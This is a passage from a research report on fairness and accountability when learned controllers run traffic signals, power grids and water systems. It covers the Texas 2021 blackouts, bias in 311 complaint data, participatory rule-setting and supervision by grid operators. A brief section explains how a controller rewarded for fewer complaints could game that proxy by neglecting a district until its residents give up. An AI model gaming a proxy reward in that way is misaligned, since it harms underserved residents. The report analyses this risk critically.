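Seattle later retimed signals across the city to give pedestrians more time, according to KUOW's *Seattle To Let Pedestrians Walk More Slowly*. The next complaint was about waiting times, in which the students had found no difference. The campaign group Seattle Neighborhood Greenways objected in *SDOT says your time doesn’t matter, unless you drive* (2021) that a draft policy would allow waits of more than two and a half minutes in six areas, including Columbia City and Rainier Beach. Its objection doesn't show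 how long people actually waited.

### Fairness at a junction and fairness between districts

In a Google study, *Fine-grained Measurement of Vehicle Delay Fairness*, Buchnik, Kalvari and colleagues (2025) used real traffic data to analyze more than 5,100 intersections in Rio de Janeiro, Hamburg and Seattle. They measured how evenly each intersection spreads delay among vehicles, and how this varies with time of day and amount of traffic. They also examined real changes to signal plans to check whether plans that reduce delay tend to make it fairer.

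Their measure uses the Gini index, which compares every driver's delay with every other driver's. For $n$ drivers with delays $x_i$ and an average delay $\bar{x}$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

*Fair Railway Network Design* (2024), which applies the Gini index $G$ to travel distances, gives the index's range as 0 for perfect equality to 1 for extreme inequality. Suppose four cars wait 10, 10, 10 and 50 seconds, an average of 20. Three pairs of cars differ by 40 seconds, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 240. The denominator is 2 × 4² × 20 = 640, so $G$ is 0.375. Doubling every wait would leave $G$ unchanged.

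An index of inequality in waiting times at an intersection can be 0 even in a badly served district. In a hypothetical city, every driver waits 10 seconds at each light in the north and 60 seconds at each light in the south. The index is 0 at every intersection because all drivers there wait equally long. In a second city, half the drivers at every intersection wait 10 seconds and half wait 60. The index is now 0.357 at every intersection, yet north and south get the same service. Pooling all the drivers doesn't reveal the difference between districts, because with equal traffic in both districts the citywide index is 0.357 in both cities. Finding that difference requires comparing the average wait in each district.

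*Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) makes both measurements in a simulation of autonomous vehicle fleets in Manhattan. It uses the Theil index, another measure of inequality, which can be split into inequality within regions and inequality between them. Under one routing method, differences between the regions where trips started accounted for only about 9% of the inequality in how much trips slowed down, but the average slowdown in the worst region was 2.5 times that in the best. A gap between places can therefore be large while contributing little to the overall index.

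### Who lost power in Texas

In February 2021, extreme cold drove up demand for electricity in Texas while power plants failed. Shortly after midnight on February 15, the grid operator, ERCOT, began ordering utilities to disconnect customers so that the whole grid would not collapse. The Texas Tribune (2021) reports that the outages were meant to last 45 minutes at a time, but some people went without power for days.

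In Harris County, which includes Houston, 91% of residents lost power at some point, for an average of 49 hours, according to the University of Houston (2021). When nearly everyone loses power, it is more useful to compare how long people went without it, or who was without it at a given moment, than who lost it at all. E&E News' *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* reports that on the morning of February 16, 62% to 77% of customers were without power in two East Austin ZIP codes that have historically been home to low-income Black and Latino residents. In the adjacent downtown ZIP code, 8% were without power.

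Three peer-reviewed studies compare many more places or households, each using a different substitute for detailed outage records. Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, used nighttime satellite images of Texas. From 13 months of images, they calculated the normal brightness of each square, about 450 meters on a side, and how much it varied. They counted a square as blacked out if it was more than 1.6 standard deviations dimmer than normal during the storm, the cutoff that best matched utilities' county totals. They then calculated the share of people affected in each census block group, which typically has fewer than 2,000 residents.

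Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022), in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, could not get detailed outage records for Harris County, so they used cell phone activity instead. They measured how far daytime activity in each of 786 census tracts fell below its January level and how long it took to recover. Grineski, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages*, surveyed 753 households in eight metropolitan areas by telephone five months after the storm.

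| Study | Difference by race or ethnicity | Difference by income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and colleagues | 33% of people without power in areas with the most minority residents, 18–19% in the whitest areas | Little difference in simple averages; higher odds in richer areas after adjustment |
| Lee and colleagues | No significant difference in the largest drop; slower recovery in Hispanic areas, on weak evidence | Larger drops in low-income areas |
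| Grineski and colleagues | 58.6 hours without power for Black households, 34.8 for white ones, after adjustment | No significant difference |

The studies disagree about income, while the evidence on race is more consistent but still mixed. In the tracts where Lee and colleagues recorded almost no activity, the median share of Black residents was 20%, compared with 12% across the county. Shah and colleagues found that race made little difference in poor areas and mattered most in wealthier ones. Their model predicts a 30% to 35% chance of an outage in the richest predominantly white areas and 70% to 80% in equally rich areas with mostly minority residents.

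Each substitute has its own errors. The satellite estimates closely matched Austin Energy's figures for 51 ZIP codes, but they missed about a quarter of the places in Houston where sensors had detected an outage. Phone activity can also fall because people have left home or stayed indoors. The survey relies on people's memories. It also included only 81 Black households, and with a sample that small, their outages could have been 35% to 112% longer.

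Estimates can also change a lot with the method. An earlier satellite analysis for the Rockefeller Foundation put the share of people who lost power at 10% to 11% in predominantly white areas and 47% in areas with many minority residents. That ratio is more than four to one, compared with less than two to one in the later paper by Shah and colleagues.

*Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* used hourly outage data from 2,447 US counties for 2018 to 2020. Many counties in Louisiana and Arkansas had both frequent outages of eight hours or more and high social vulnerability. But the study can't show how utilities treated particular neighborhoods, because a county can contain both rich and poor ones and most outages coincided with severe weather.

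### Separating the causes

A neighborhood may lose power because a utility disconnects it, because other circuits are exempt from disconnection, or because its equipment fails. The outage may last longer if repair crews go elsewhere first. *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards* (2022) compares two events to try to separate some of these causes. It treats the Texas blackouts as mainly the result of operators' decisions, and the outages after Hurricane Ida as evidence of how utilities restore power after damage. The Texas storm also damaged equipment, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the causes.

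The exemptions are the easiest cause to test. Texas law gives priority to areas with critical facilities such as hospitals, fire stations and water treatment plants. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, about 22% of block groups have at least one. In poor and middle-income areas, predominantly white block groups have more than four times as many per 1,000 people as those with more minority residents. But Shah and colleagues found that having such a facility lowered the odds of an outage by only 16%, which would reduce a 25% chance to about 22%. They conclude that critical facilities don't explain the racial gap. Their test may understate the effect because utilities protect circuits rather than block groups, and a hospital's circuit can also supply homes in the next block group.

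Exemptions matter more as a shortage gets worse. Suppose a utility has 100 equal circuits, of which 40 are exempt. If it must disconnect 10 at a time, it can rotate the outage among the other 60 in 45-minute turns, so each is off once every four and a half hours. If it must disconnect 60, all 60 non-exempt circuits stay off until the shortage eases, and the exemptions alone determine who has power.

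The utility Oncor gave a similar reason for its long outages in Texas. In E&E News' *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*, a spokesperson said that technical factors determined where the outages were, and that the crisis was too severe for the short, rotating outages Oncor had planned. The spokesperson denied that wealthy Dallas neighborhoods had kept their power.

Some of the racial gap reflects which counties lost the most supply. When Shah and colleagues compared only places within the same county, the effect of race changed substantially, but the odds of an outage still rose by about 1% for each percentage point of minority residents. An area where 80% of residents belonged to a minority therefore had about 1.8 times the odds of an area where 20% did. Utilities' choices about which circuits to disconnect or years of poor maintenance could explain this, but testing either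 explanation would require detailed records of disconnections and equipment failures. Lee and colleagues interpret their results as inequality in how operators managed the outages, but phone activity looks the same whether a utility disconnected a street or a frozen line failed.

### Water

There is much less evidence on water. The clearest result is from the survey by Grineski and colleagues, in which Black households went without running water for an adjusted average of 57.0 hours and white households for 31.6. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 5 to 45 hours. The power outages may have caused some of the gap. *Boil water notices as health-risk communication* explains that power failures kept treatment plants from moving water, while pipes froze and leaked. It counts 1,105 boil water notices, affecting about 14.5 million Texans, but doesn't compare neighborhoods.

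Lee and colleagues used calls to Houston's 311 helpline about water problems as a sign of burst pipes. Low-income areas and areas with many Black residents had more calls relative to their population and size. Those figures depend on who calls, and a pipe that bursts inside a badly insulated house is little evidence of how the utility ran its pumps.

*A data-driven approach to quantify disparities in power outages* cites research showing that inadequate water and sanitation are common in US communities with many American Indian and Alaska Native households. That research concerns access to service, not the operation of an existing network. Studies that compare everyday water pressure or sewer flooding across neighborhoods are hard to find, so there is little basis for predicting whom a learned pump or valve controller would put at risk.

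### How a learned controller could inherit the gaps

None of these findings concerns a learned controller, and no published study appears to have measured outcomes by neighborhood while such a controller was in live service. The evaluations of the I-24 speed limits came closest, but they did not compare neighborhoods. Any claim about whether learned controllers would widen or narrow existing gaps is therefore an inference.

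Missing sensors could widen differences in service between neighborhoods. Suppose the north of a city has detectors at 9 of its 10 intersections and the south at 3 of its 10, with equal traffic at each intersection. A new policy saves every driver 10 seconds at each northern intersection and adds 15 seconds at each southern one. Counting one driver per intersection, the detectors record 90 seconds saved and 45 lost, so the new policy earns more reward than the old one, even though it actually saves 100 seconds and loses 150.

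Phone data can make up for missing detectors but may leave some people out. Google's *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI* describes a system that models intersections using driving trends from Google Maps. Google lists 12 cities where the system is live, including all three in the fairness study by Buchnik and colleagues. The system gives engineers information about intersections without expensive sensors, which could help neglected areas. But driving trends don't include pedestrians, and they presumably include fewer drivers in places where fewer people use the app.

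Historical data could preserve the effects of past neglect. If people avoid a crossing because the waits are long, the records will show little demand there. A controller that minimizes total delay would then open the crossing less often, as in the side-street calculation, and the low demand would seem to justify the long waits.

The list of protected circuits would limit even a controller designed to be fair. In the example with 100 circuits, a policy could share outages more evenly among the 60 circuits it may disconnect, but it could not move outages to the other 40. If the list protected more circuits in some neighborhoods than in others, a policy that followed it could still concentrate outages in the less protected ones. Correcting that would require changing the list, or rewiring circuits so that protecting a hospital doesn't also protect the houses around it.

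### What a distributional audit needs

An agency can use a distributional audit to look for differences in service between neighborhoods without waiting for complaints. The audit needs outcomes by place, population data for the same places, a comparison period, and a threshold for action that the agency sets before it sees the results.

An audit should measure outcomes with data from a source other than the controller's own sensors, because otherwise it will miss the same people the sensors miss. On I-24, the learned policy looked better in data from the radar that guided the speed limits than in data from the cameras. The audit should also compare small areas. Texas counties, for example, are so large that their averages can hide differences between neighborhoods.

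Census data describe a neighborhood's residents, who may not be the people using the service. Bronnum and colleagues surveyed pedestrians near Rainier Avenue and found that only 54% of those in Columbia City and 60% of those in Rainier Beach lived in the neighborhood where they were surveyed. This matters less for home electricity and water, since residents are the main users.

The comparison period shows whether a gap is new. Suppose a city about to install learned signal controllers decides that it will investigate if the average pedestrian wait in its poorest districts rises by more than 5 seconds relative to the wait elsewhere. After the change, the average wait in those districts rises from 52 seconds to 58, while the wait elsewhere falls from 48 to 45. Because the poorest districts have only a quarter of the city's pedestrians, the citywide average still improves slightly, from 49 seconds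 to about 48. But the gap has grown by 9 seconds, from 4 to 13, so the city investigates. Without the earlier measurements, it would not know how much of the 13-second gap existed before the change.

The audit also needs enough data to detect a change of that size. If individual waits vary as much as they did in the Seattle study, measuring the change in the gap to within 2 seconds requires about 3,800 waits in each group of districts, both before and after. These waits would have to come from many intersections, because waits at the same signal tend to be similar. Automatic logs could supply that many if they record when people arrive and when the light changes.

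Setting the threshold in advance keeps the agency from deciding afterwards that whatever gap it found is acceptable, and also protects it from false alarms. An auditor who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one apparent difference by chance. Lee and colleagues made six main comparisons of power outages and found two differences, one of them significant only at the looser 10% level. None of the three Texas studies set a level at which a gap would require action, because they were meant to find out whether gaps existed.

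Access to data may be the hardest requirement to meet. The satellite method works for blackouts because anyone can buy or download nighttime images of a city, but satellites cannot record how long pedestrians wait or how low water pressure falls in a home. To measure those, an auditor needs the agency's records, separate instruments, or people to time waits at crosswalks.

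## Who complains, and what happens when residents are asked

A distributional audit requires money and data, but residents complain without being asked, and cities already use their complaints to plan traffic control. Riverside, California, bases its list of 51 intersections that might need a signal partly on residents' requests, according to The Raincross Gazette's *City's 2026 Signal Priority List Highlights Top Traffic Needs*. Few complaints after an agency installs a learned controller are reassuring only if people are likely to complain when the controller makes their service worse.

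### Why a harm may produce no complaint

Suppose a learned signal controller adds 20 seconds to the daily trips of 20,000 drivers. Together they lose 111 hours a day, but a five-minute call to complain would take each driver as long as the delay on 15 trips. Most wouldn't find it worth calling, even if the call were certain to work.

The cause is also hard to see. A driver who notices the delay cannot know whether it comes from the new controller, an old timer or heavy traffic. Because the old controller is gone, only someone with records from before the change can tell that the light used to turn green 20 seconds sooner.

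A driver who does suspect the signal still has to find out who is responsible. The vendor trained the policy, the agency approved the reward and an operator runs the system, so each can truthfully say that others made part of the decision. Public bodies pass complaints around even when no vendor is involved. *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) describes a pothole on a busy Beijing commuter route that stayed unfixed for months because two bureaus and a street office each deferred to the others.

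According to Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems*, a city receives a report only if someone notices the problem, cares enough to report it, has the means to do so, and trusts that reporting will help. The chances of each step multiply, so if 1 in 10 of the 20,000 drivers notice the delay, 1 in 5 of those suspect the signal, half of those know whom to call and 1 in 20 of those call, the agency gets 10 complaints. In a district where each step is half as likely, the same harm to the same number of people produces an average of 0.6 complaints, so the agency will probably hear from one person or nobody.

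### Complaints compared with the state of the streets

Many North American cities take non-emergency complaints through a service called 311. A neighborhood with few reports may have few problems or few people who call. In *Bias in smart city governance*, Kontokosta and Hong (2021) used inspectors' pavement scores for 29,884 stretches of street in Kansas City, Missouri, to tell these cases apart.

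The researchers split the city into squares 500 meters wide and predicted the number of complaints about street conditions in each, based on its pavement scores, length of street and number of properties. They then divided the actual number of complaints by the predicted number to get each square's reporting rate. The city had also surveyed residents and received 21,046 responses over four years.

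| | Squares with fewer complaints than predicted | Squares with more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average pavement score (out of 100) | 48 | 68 |
| Satisfaction with street maintenance (out of 5) | 2.15 | 2.91 |
| Median household income | $35,626 | $76,768 |
| White residents | 34% | 80% |

The method creates part of the gap in pavement scores, because bad pavement raises the prediction and so lowers the reporting rate. But people in the under-reporting areas were also less satisfied with their streets, and the satisfaction scores aren't used in the calculation. These residents did use 311, but mostly for safety problems, particularly the condition of buildings. Kontokosta and Hong conclude that people with serious problems save their complaints for those. If so, people in a neighborhood with dangerous buildings are unlikely to call about a slow traffic light.

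Kontokosta and Hong then compared three ways of dividing about 1,665 pothole repairs. The poorest quarter of neighborhoods would get 25% of the repairs if the city followed complaints, 33% if it followed pavement scores, and 38% if it followed complaints corrected for each area's reporting rate. The city took a median of four days to fix a reported pothole in both kinds of area, so anyone who checked only how it handled the complaints it received could have concluded that it was fair.

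### How duplicate reports reveal the reporting rate

Few services have an independent inspection score. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to estimate reporting rates from the complaints alone. When a tree falls, nobody at the city knows when it fell, and if nobody reports it, the city doesn't know that it fell at all. But the first report establishes that the tree is down. If people report independently at a steady rate $\lambda$, the number of further reports before an inspector arrives reveals that rate:

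$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\text{reports after the first, over all incidents}}{\text{days between first report and inspection, over all incidents}}.$$

The average delay before the first report is then $1/\lambda$.

Suppose two neighborhoods each report 50 fallen trees, and inspectors take 10 days to reach each one. The 50 trees in each neighborhood then wait a total of 500 days for inspection. The first neighborhood sends 100 duplicate reports in that time, a rate of 0.2 per tree per day, so a fallen tree there waits 5 days on average for its first report. The second sends 25, a rate of 0.05, and a tree there waits 20 days. If someone else clears any unreported tree after 30 days, the first neighborhood reports nearly all of its fallen trees and the second only 78%. The first therefore had about 50 fallen trees and the second about 64, although both reported 50.

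Liu and colleagues applied the method to reports about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020, and to more than 900,000 reports in Chicago. In both cities, people reported urgent problems faster and reporting rates varied widely between neighborhoods. The estimated delays before a first report in two New York boroughs were as follows:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
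| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Tree roots affecting a sewer or sidewalk | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The differences between rows are much larger than those between boroughs. Root problems are often underground, and parks inspectors told the researchers that most residents find them hard to spot. If residents take four to seven months to first complain about a problem they can't easily see, they could take even longer to complain about the effect of a reward function.

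In New York, areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents reported problems faster, though each of these differences was small on its own. In Manhattan, the city dealt with the most dangerous trees within 2 days of the problem arising, compared with 14 days in Queens. Differences in reporting were only part of the inequality, because people in the Bronx reported quickly and still waited a long time for the work.

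The method could work for a broken signal or a flooded underpass, which several strangers might report separately. It would be much less useful for a red light that is always 20 seconds too long, because that problem doesn't start at a particular moment or end with a repair. Liu and colleagues also say the method does not easily handle private problems, such as bedbugs in an apartment. Low water pressure in a home would presumably raise the same difficulty.

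Complaint counts can also change when the service stays the same. Boston launched a new 311 app in August 2015, and requests then rose by 82% across the city and by 234% in Jamaica Plain, a neighborhood that Data-Smart City Solutions describes as younger and better educated than average. If the city had installed learned traffic signals that summer, comparing counts from before and after would have made it look as if the signals had made traffic much worse, especially in Jamaica Plain.

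### Airport noise and the people who call every day

Anyone who hears a plane knows what is making the noise, so aircraft noise lacks one of the obstacles described above. Complaints are still a poor measure of how many people it bothers. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns, 2025* counts 26,390 complaints and inquiries from 6,947 people. Of those people, 168 sent 16,291, or 62% of the total, and the other 6,779 sent about 1.5 each. One resident of Denton, Texas, sent 3,387, more than nine a day.

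Complaints to individual airports have been even more concentrated. Dourado and Russell (2016), in *Airport Noise NIMBYism*, found that two people at one address in Washington, DC, made 78% of the complaints to Reagan National Airport in 2015. In Denver, one person who lived 30 miles from the airport made 73%. Dourado and Russell worry that a few callers have pushed regulators into setting noise standards that are too strict, but their evidence for this is circumstantial. The concentration of complaints also doesn't show that the noise leaves other residents undisturbed. Some may have called once, seen no change and given up.

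Counting callers instead of complaints would be an easy improvement. San Francisco's airport received 890,376 complaints from 9,561 callers in 2015. A household that complains repeatedly has much less effect on the number of callers, though that number still leaves out everyone who never called.

### A controller trained on complaint counts

Putting complaints in the reward function gives the public a say, not just traffic engineers, but it could favor districts where drivers complain more often. In a made-up example, two districts each have 10,000 drivers, and every driver loses 60 seconds a day at badly timed signals. If 1 driver in 200 complains each month in the north and 1 in 1,000 does in the south, the city receives 50 complaints from the north and 10 from the south.

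The controller has some spare green time, with which it can save every northern driver 20 seconds or every southern driver 40. If complaints fall in proportion to delay, the two choices look like this:

| Choice | Complaints from the north | Complaints from the south | Total | Time saved per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help the north | 33 | 10 | 43 | 56 hours |
| Help the south | 50 | 3 | 53 | 111 hours |

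A controller rewarded for fewer complaints helps the north, although helping the south would save twice as much time. It would still choose the north if southern drivers stood to gain almost five times as much. Multiplying the south's complaints by five corrects the choice, but the city would first have to know the reporting rates.

The reward can also rise when nobody's service improves. If half of the southern drivers who complain decide that complaining is pointless and stop, the city gets 5 fewer complaints and the reward goes up, so the controller can be rewarded for neglecting a district until its residents give up.

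Researchers have begun to apply RL to complaint systems. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) uses it to manage New York's capacity for classifying complaints, and treats the number of complaints as a possibly biased signal of the need for housing help. The same assumption is a sensible starting point for using these records to judge a traffic controller.

### Beijing's 12345 hotline

Beijing uses complaints more systematically than most cities. Its 12345 hotline received 25.8 million requests in 2025, according to the city government's annual analysis, *北京 12345 市民服务热线 2025 年度数据分析报告* (2026). These include questions and suggestions as well as complaints. Li and colleagues explain that since a 2019 reform, software has sent each case to a responsible office, which makes it harder for agencies to pass complaints to one another. The city ranks offices every month by how quickly they respond, how many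 cases they resolve and how satisfied the callers are.

Officials also cite the hotline as evidence that traffic has improved. Qianlong's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026), a news report about AI-controlled traffic lights, says traffic problems reported to the hotline fell 23% at a junction on Changchun Street where the city had widened a bicycle lane, removed a lane and improved the left-turn signals. For the 13 junctions in a separate AI pilot, it says only that travel had clearly improved. The article doesn't give the number of complaints at Changchun Street. A fall from 13 to 10 would be 23% and could easily be chance. The reported 30% fall in accidents and 50% gain in bicycle efficiency are more direct measures of the redesign.

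Citywide, traffic requests rose 28% in 2025 to 1.385 million, which the city attributes to more vehicles competing for limited space. The rise doesn't show that the signals got worse, since the largest groups of requests concerned parking and ride-hailing, and only 6% were about congestion. It could even be a good sign, if more people called because they expected an answer.

The satisfaction figures have a similar weakness. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Transport (2026) reports that its complaint cases rose 33% in 2025 while 99.3% ended in satisfaction. The satisfaction rate describes how the commission handled cases, so it can be high even when complaints rise, and it leaves out people who never raised a case. Li and colleagues warn that tying these rates to officials' careers increases the pressure to game them. The rates are a proxy objective, which people can exploit just as a learned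 policy can.

### Letting people build the rule

An agency can also ask people what they want before anything goes wrong. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (*WeBuildAI*, 2019) tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries. Sending food to the nearest pantry saves driving, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the poorest people get less. The charity's staff had been choosing recipients by hand, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations.

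Twenty-three people took part: 3 staff members, 8 people from recipient organizations, 6 volunteers and 6 donors. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, poverty rate, time since the last donation and other factors. A program then found the weights for these factors that best matched each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and the 15 who finished the study chose whether that rule or the program's weights represented them better.

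For every new donation, each person's model ranks all the recipients. The Borda rule then combines the rankings, giving a recipient more points the higher each model ranks it. Participants agreed, on average, to give 46% of the voting power to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. One staff member's model had about five times the weight of one recipient's.

The researchers tested the resulting rule on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, where 100 is extreme inequality, fell from 68 under the staff's choices to 42 under the rule. The half of the organizations that received least got about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. Median travel distance also fell, from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

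These results are good, but they don't show how much participation contributed. Staff had been picking recipients they remembered, and almost any program that considered the whole list would spread donations more evenly. Choosing at random gave a Gini index of 32. The study didn't compare the results with those of a rule the researchers wrote by themselves, which would be the fairest test.

The clearest benefit was what the staff learned by asking volunteers directly. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some gave recipients' needs just as much weight. One staff member reflected that the charity probably heard only from the people who minded driving, which would explain why complaints had misled the staff.

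All but one of the participants were white, and the process left out the people who eat the food. The researchers' reasons for leaving them out were that clients rarely know how the food reaches the pantry and that the charity had no contact details for them. Pantry staff spoke for them instead. A city that invited only drivers and transport staff to set a traffic signal's objective could give similar reasons for leaving out pedestrians.

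### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's school district asked a team at MIT to redesign its bus routes and start times. The team used a conventional optimizer that did not learn. The publicly stated goals were to let teenagers start later so they could get the sleep they need, let young children finish earlier, cut costs, and divide the good start times more fairly between racial groups. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that consultation reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff. The schedule the district released in December changed the start times of 84% of schools, some by two hours or more.

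Parents organized within days. A petition gathered nearly 9,000 signatures, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), and more than 80 people signed up to speak at a school committee meeting. The district dropped the plan on December 22 (Associated Press, 2017) but kept the new bus routes, which save $3 million to $5 million a year.

Nobody took a representative sample of the plan's opponents, so their overall makeup is unknown. Some evidence suggests that privileged families blocked a fair plan. The MIT team noticed that most critics at the meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, and WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) describes the audience as mostly white. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, arguing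 that poorer households would find it hardest to adjust. WGBH quotes a single mother of five who could not afford after-school care. In the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, the parents and students of the Boston Education Justice Alliance objected to the lack of transparency.

The plan's fairness figures also help explain the anger. Before the plan, 10% of white elementary students started before 8 a.m., compared with 31% of Black students and 27% of Latino students. Under the plan, just under half of each group would have started that early. This was much more equal, but it meant early starts for a larger share of young children in all three groups. Teenagers would have gained in exchange, and across all ages more students in every group would have started between 8 and 9.

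The consultation had not shown families what their own schedules would be. A parent can support more sleep for teenagers and still object when a six-year-old's start time moves from 9:30 to 7:15. Joichi Ito, then at MIT, thought people would have preferred the new schedule overall if they had understood what the algorithm was optimizing. He may be right, but nobody tested this, and The Regulatory Review suggests that the changes might have been unacceptable however well the district explained them.

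Boston's families could protest because the change was large, they knew the old and new start times, and a single school committee was responsible. A driver at a badly timed light has none of these advantages. If a learned signal delayed the same families by a few seconds at every junction, they would be unlikely to protest, so an agency can't take the absence of protest as consent.

### From opinions to numbers

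If an agency doesn't ask people how much a side-street driver's wait should count, the engineers who write the reward will decide. That is a good reason to ask, even if the engineers are careful. The answers can also be useful, as they were when Minnesota limited ramp waits after its telephone survey.

Broad statements of values are less useful. In *WeBuildAI*, every participant cared about both efficiency and fairness, but they disagreed about how to balance them. If all the residents near the side street in the theory section said they cared about both, their answer would be consistent with a green light every 30, 120 or 346 seconds.

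Asking residents to choose between specific intervals reveals more about how they weigh side-street delay against main-road delay. Suppose a resident prefers the 120-second interval to the 346-second one. The shorter interval adds 2.9 seconds of main-road delay for each second it saves on the side street, so the resident must give a side-street second at least 2.9 times the weight of a main-road second. If the same resident also prefers 120 seconds to 30, which would add 33 seconds of main-road delay for each second saved, the weight must be below 33. Further comparisons could narrow this range, provided the resident answers consistently.

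Combining different people's answers still requires weights, now in the form of each group's share of the vote. Suppose main-road drivers rank the intervals 346, 120 and 30 seconds, side-street drivers rank them in the opposite order, and traffic staff rank them 120, 346 and 30. Under the Borda rule, each vote gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and none to its third. If the three groups have 40, 30 and 30 of 100 votes, 120 seconds wins with 130 points, against 110 for 346 seconds and 60 for 30 seconds. If they have 60, 20 and 20, 346 seconds wins with 140 points, against 120 for 120 seconds and 40 for 30 seconds. The rankings are the same in both cases, so whoever divides the votes determines which interval wins.

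The way an agency asks can also change the answer. One manager at 412 Food Rescue prioritized poverty and income when she wrote a scoring rule, but practical matters such as travel time when she compared pairs of recipients. She kept the model based on her comparisons because it better matched how the work was done. Another manager might reasonably have kept the scoring rule, since the exercise was meant to improve on existing practice.

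People can also choose only from the options they are given. A panel choosing between three intervals for the side street, for example, could not ask for a detector instead. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices*, which examines algorithms that assign students to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences may hinder social justice and that people need more expressive ways to take part.

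A panel could also set limits instead of weights. In the earlier example of 100 electrical circuits, 40 are protected, so a shortage that requires turning off 60 leaves all the unprotected circuits without power. If a panel required that every unprotected home have power at least a quarter of the time, the utility could protect no more than 20 circuits, and the other 80 would take turns. The panel could then argue about which 20 to remove from the protected list. For a drought, it could rank the restrictions so that lawn watering stops before anyone's tap pressure falls.

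Getting a representative group of residents to take part remains a problem. *WeBuildAI* asked participants to attend four or five sessions over a year, and 8 of the 23 dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. Standing boards such as Seattle's also depend on people with time to serve. Kansas City's survey avoided much of this problem by sampling residents at random within each council district. It found that the residents least satisfied with their streets lived in areas where 311 received fewer complaints than the condition of the pavement would predict. A similar survey could ask residents how long they wait at a crossing or how often their water pressure drops, which they could answer without knowing that a controller was involved.

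## Human operators as supervisors

Complaints and surveys reveal bad service only after people have experienced it. A trained operator can stop a bad decision before it takes effect if the controller only recommends actions and a person carries them out.

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) argues for keeping human operators as supervisors because a large grid needs coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanation, which only people can reasonably provide today. Operators may also have information the model lacks, for example that a crew is repairing a switch the plan depends on. They must be able to justify their actions to regulators, as Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022) point out in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*. An operator who can't explain a recommendation therefore has a good reason to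 refuse it.

### When a power line overloads

European electricity markets account for the limits on lines between trading zones but not within them, so a day's trades can require more power than some lines can carry. Operators look for this congestion in forecasts, usually starting the day before.

Operators check whether any line would exceed its limit, both in normal operation and if a single component failed (the N-1 rule). Suppose two identical lines feed a town, each at 60% of its limit. If one failed, the other would have to carry 120%, so the operator has to act in advance. This check would flag the district in an earlier example whose only two lines ran at 99% of their limits. The one-step shield accepted that layout.

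The cheapest remedy for grid congestion is a new substation layout, and both grid companies in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) still rely on operators' experience to choose it. If a new layout isn't enough, the companies pay for redispatch (changing power plants' output) or arrange trades that offset the flow.

An RL policy would help with the search for a substation layout. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, tried this in a simulation of a region where it expected new solar parks to overload the lines. The controller could rearrange seven substations. There are about 200 layouts that change one substation, 15,000 that change two, and 600,000 that change three. At one second per layout, checking them all would take a week.

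Viebahn and colleagues compared controllers on one simulated day. A simple controller that made the best single change at each step reduced overloads but did not eliminate them. The RL policy, which planned ahead, eliminated them by changing two or three substations. Because the day was simulated, the result doesn't show whether an operator would have accepted the policy's plan.

### The tool in TenneT's control room

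GridOptions, which TenneT later put into its control room, uses a search method instead of RL. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* that it calculates line loads for every permitted layout of nine substations, then searches for good sequences of layouts for the next day. Each search minimizes a weighted sum of five quantities: line loads in normal operation, line loads after a failure, how often the layout changes, how many substations are split, and how much switching each change takes. Repeating the search with many random sets of weights produces 20 to 30 plans with different trade-offs, so nobody has to fix the weights in advance. A simple plan often cuts the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%.

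A new set of plans every evening took too long to compute and gave operators too much to absorb, because they have to understand an unfamiliar layout before they can use it. TenneT therefore tests a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast and updates the list less often, for example monthly, after going through new plans with the operators. Operators would also need time to understand the layouts a learned policy proposes. They would need the most time to check layouts nobody has considered, although finding these is the policy's main attraction.

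At this scale, learning may also have little left to improve. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) uses TenneT's data to find every full-day plan with the best possible trade-offs under a simplified model of the grid.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it. Each did 11 small tasks. Four operators needed no help, the other four needed some, and nobody failed. The operators' average trust in AI tools was 69 out of 100.

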